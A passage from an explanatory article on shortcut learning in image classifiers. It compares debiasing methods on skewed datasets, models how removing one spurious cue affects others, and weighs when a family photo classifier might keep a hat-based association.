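- healthy and cancerous tissue, with the colour cast of two hospitals
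- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with their size

The follicle pictures were naturally skewed. The researchers cut each of the other four collections down to 1,000 pictures in two versions, one in which 98% of the pictures in each class followed the association and one in which only one class was skewed. Each small group had eight pictures for training and two for validation, which is used to choose a method's settings.

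They first trained a ResNet-18 normally on each version, then applied every method to that same network. The table gives means over the nine tests, calculated from the published results with true group labels.

| Method | Accuracy averaged over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
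| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the best group average in six tests and the second best in two. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it was best in four tests and RR-ClArC was best in three. Only CFKD clearly helped with both versions of the hair pictures.

Every method also failed in some cases. On one version of the tissue pictures, CFKD did not improve average group accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't find the reason because they lacked the expertise to judge whether an edited piece of tissue looked right. RR-ClArC was very sensitive to its settings. With SpRAy's estimated labels instead of true labels, it scored 68.8% on the follicles, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Deep feature reweighting often had nothing to learn from because the network already classified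 all 32 retraining pictures correctly.

For most of the methods, the validation set was an unreliable guide to the best settings. With only two validation pictures from a group, a model that is right half the time on that group has a 25% chance of getting both right, so about five out of 20 such models will look perfect. On one version of the hair pictures, applying P-ClArC near the start of the network did best on the validation set, but applying it to a middle layer did best on the test set.

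The ranking deserves some caution. Bender is also first author on the paper that introduced CFKD. The teacher in these tests was a model trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that the album-sized collections lacked. Such a teacher is a fair stand-in for a human expert, but the other methods had no such help. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse training pictures, against its inventors' advice, and group DRO started from a network that had already memorised the exceptions. On the follicle data, with 93 pictures per group, deep feature reweighting came second, at 82.7%.

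The hat album, with 40 and 30 counterexamples, lies between those extremes, so the simpler methods might do better on it than they do in the table. CFKD also suits the family, because anyone in the house can tell a child from an adult.

### Whether removing one shortcut strengthens another

Removing a model's reliance on a hat in beach photos may leave its reliance on the sand. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Zhiheng Li et al., 2023) reported that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. Its UrbanCars images have two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car.

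Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a simplified linear model with equal numbers in each class and cues that are independent within a class. Each cue adds or subtracts a fixed amount, its log-odds:

amount = ln(u / (1 − u)), where u is the share of training pictures in which the cue agrees with the label

In this example, a face cue is right 80% of the time (1.39), hats agree with the label 90% of the time (2.20), and sand agrees 75% of the time (1.10). The table shows the totals for a child whose face the model reads correctly. A positive total means the model answers "child". In the last two columns, someone has edited every training picture so that one cue appears at random.

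| Child | No editing | Sand edited | Hats edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hat, on sand | 4.68 | 3.58 | 2.48 |
| Bareheaded, on sand | 0.29 | −0.81 | 2.48 |
| In a hat, elsewhere | 2.48 | 3.58 | 0.29 |
| Bareheaded, elsewhere | −1.91 | −0.81 | 0.29 |

Before any editing, the model recognises a bareheaded child on the beach only because the sand makes up for the missing hat. When the sand cue is removed, the model gets that child wrong. The weight on the hat is still 2.20, but someone who looked only at this group would conclude that the remedy had strengthened the hat shortcut. The worst total has nevertheless risen from −1.91 to −0.81, and Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts.

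The order of the edits also matters. Editing only the hats is enough here, because the face then affects the model's output more than the sand does. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, therefore tries each candidate edit, measures how much it changes the output, and handles the one with the largest effect first.

The other risk is bad edits, which change the face along with the hat. The model in the table tolerates such errors in up to 8% of the accepted edits when only the hats are edited, and up to 50% when the sand is edited too. But in Alavi's simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero when the remaining cues matched the labels perfectly, so a person should check a sample of the edits. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a version of PEEL with ready-made, exact edits beat methods that use group labels. With edits from an image generator, it did less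 well than with exact edits but improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks.

#### Camera traces behave differently

Stojnić and colleagues made existing encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, less sensitive to JPEG compression by adding a single linear layer. They trained the layer in alternation with a classifier that learned to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The layer learned to make the classifier as uncertain as possible while keeping its own output close to the encoder's original output. The encoders also became less sensitive to other camera traces that the training had not targeted, and their ability to recognise objects stayed the same or improved slightly.

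Altering the training pictures also worked, but blurring alone had little effect on traces of the camera itself. Combining blurring with random colour changes and greyscale greatly reduced sensitivity to both kinds of trace. A ResNet-50 trained this way also did better on unusual versions of ImageNet, rising from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The added layer helped most with the encoders that had been most sensitive, and sometimes harmed DINOv2, which was already less sensitive.

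Stojnić and colleagues' result can be reconciled with Li's, although they say the two contradict each other. Compression, resizing and camera make all leave fine patterns in the pixels, and the team found that correlating only compression with the labels also made a network more sensitive to the other two. If a network uses much the same features to detect all three, suppressing those features affects all three. A background and an object beside a car share no such features, so a model can stop relying on one while still relying on the other.

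The remedies also differ in that retraining a network to predict object labels rewards it for finding a replacement for the suppressed cue, while the added layer never trains on those labels and gets no such reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because the altered training pictures also reduced several traces at once in a network that was learning labels. The team measured other camera traces, not backgrounds or objects. A network that can no longer use compression might rely more on the beach, and these measurements would not show it. An experiment with two camera traces and two visible cues in the same collection could separate these explanations.

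Sand and hats in the hat album seem more like the backgrounds and objects that appear with the cars than like two camera traces. The owner should therefore repeat the tests for every suspected cue after removing one cue, and check the groups in which two cues disagree.

### When to keep the association

If the classifier will only ever sort this family's photographs, removing the association may make it worse. The hat rule gets 93% of the pictures right in the album and 56% next door, against 80% in both places for the weaker face cue. If s is the share of pictures that come from households like the neighbours', the hat rule is better as long as:

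93 − 37s > 80, so s < 35%

If the face cue is right 90% of the time, the limit drops to 8%. Keeping the spurious feature helps less when the core feature is more accurate.

A filter that is more accurate on average can still fail completely for one child. If the owner used the hat rule to keep children off a public page, it would let through 40 of the album's 400 pictures of children, compared with 80 for the weaker face cue. But those 40 are all the pictures of bareheaded children, so if a daughter stopped wearing hats, the filter would miss every new picture of her. The family's habits will change as the children grow, so the owner would have to repeat the tests about every year.

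Some shortcuts also help with other tasks. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to compression were better at telling generated pictures from real ones, because both depend on fine pixel patterns.

A last layer is small and quick to train, so the program could keep two on top of the same network, one trained on the album as it is and one trained on balanced groups. It would use the first for the family's new pictures and the second for everyone else's.
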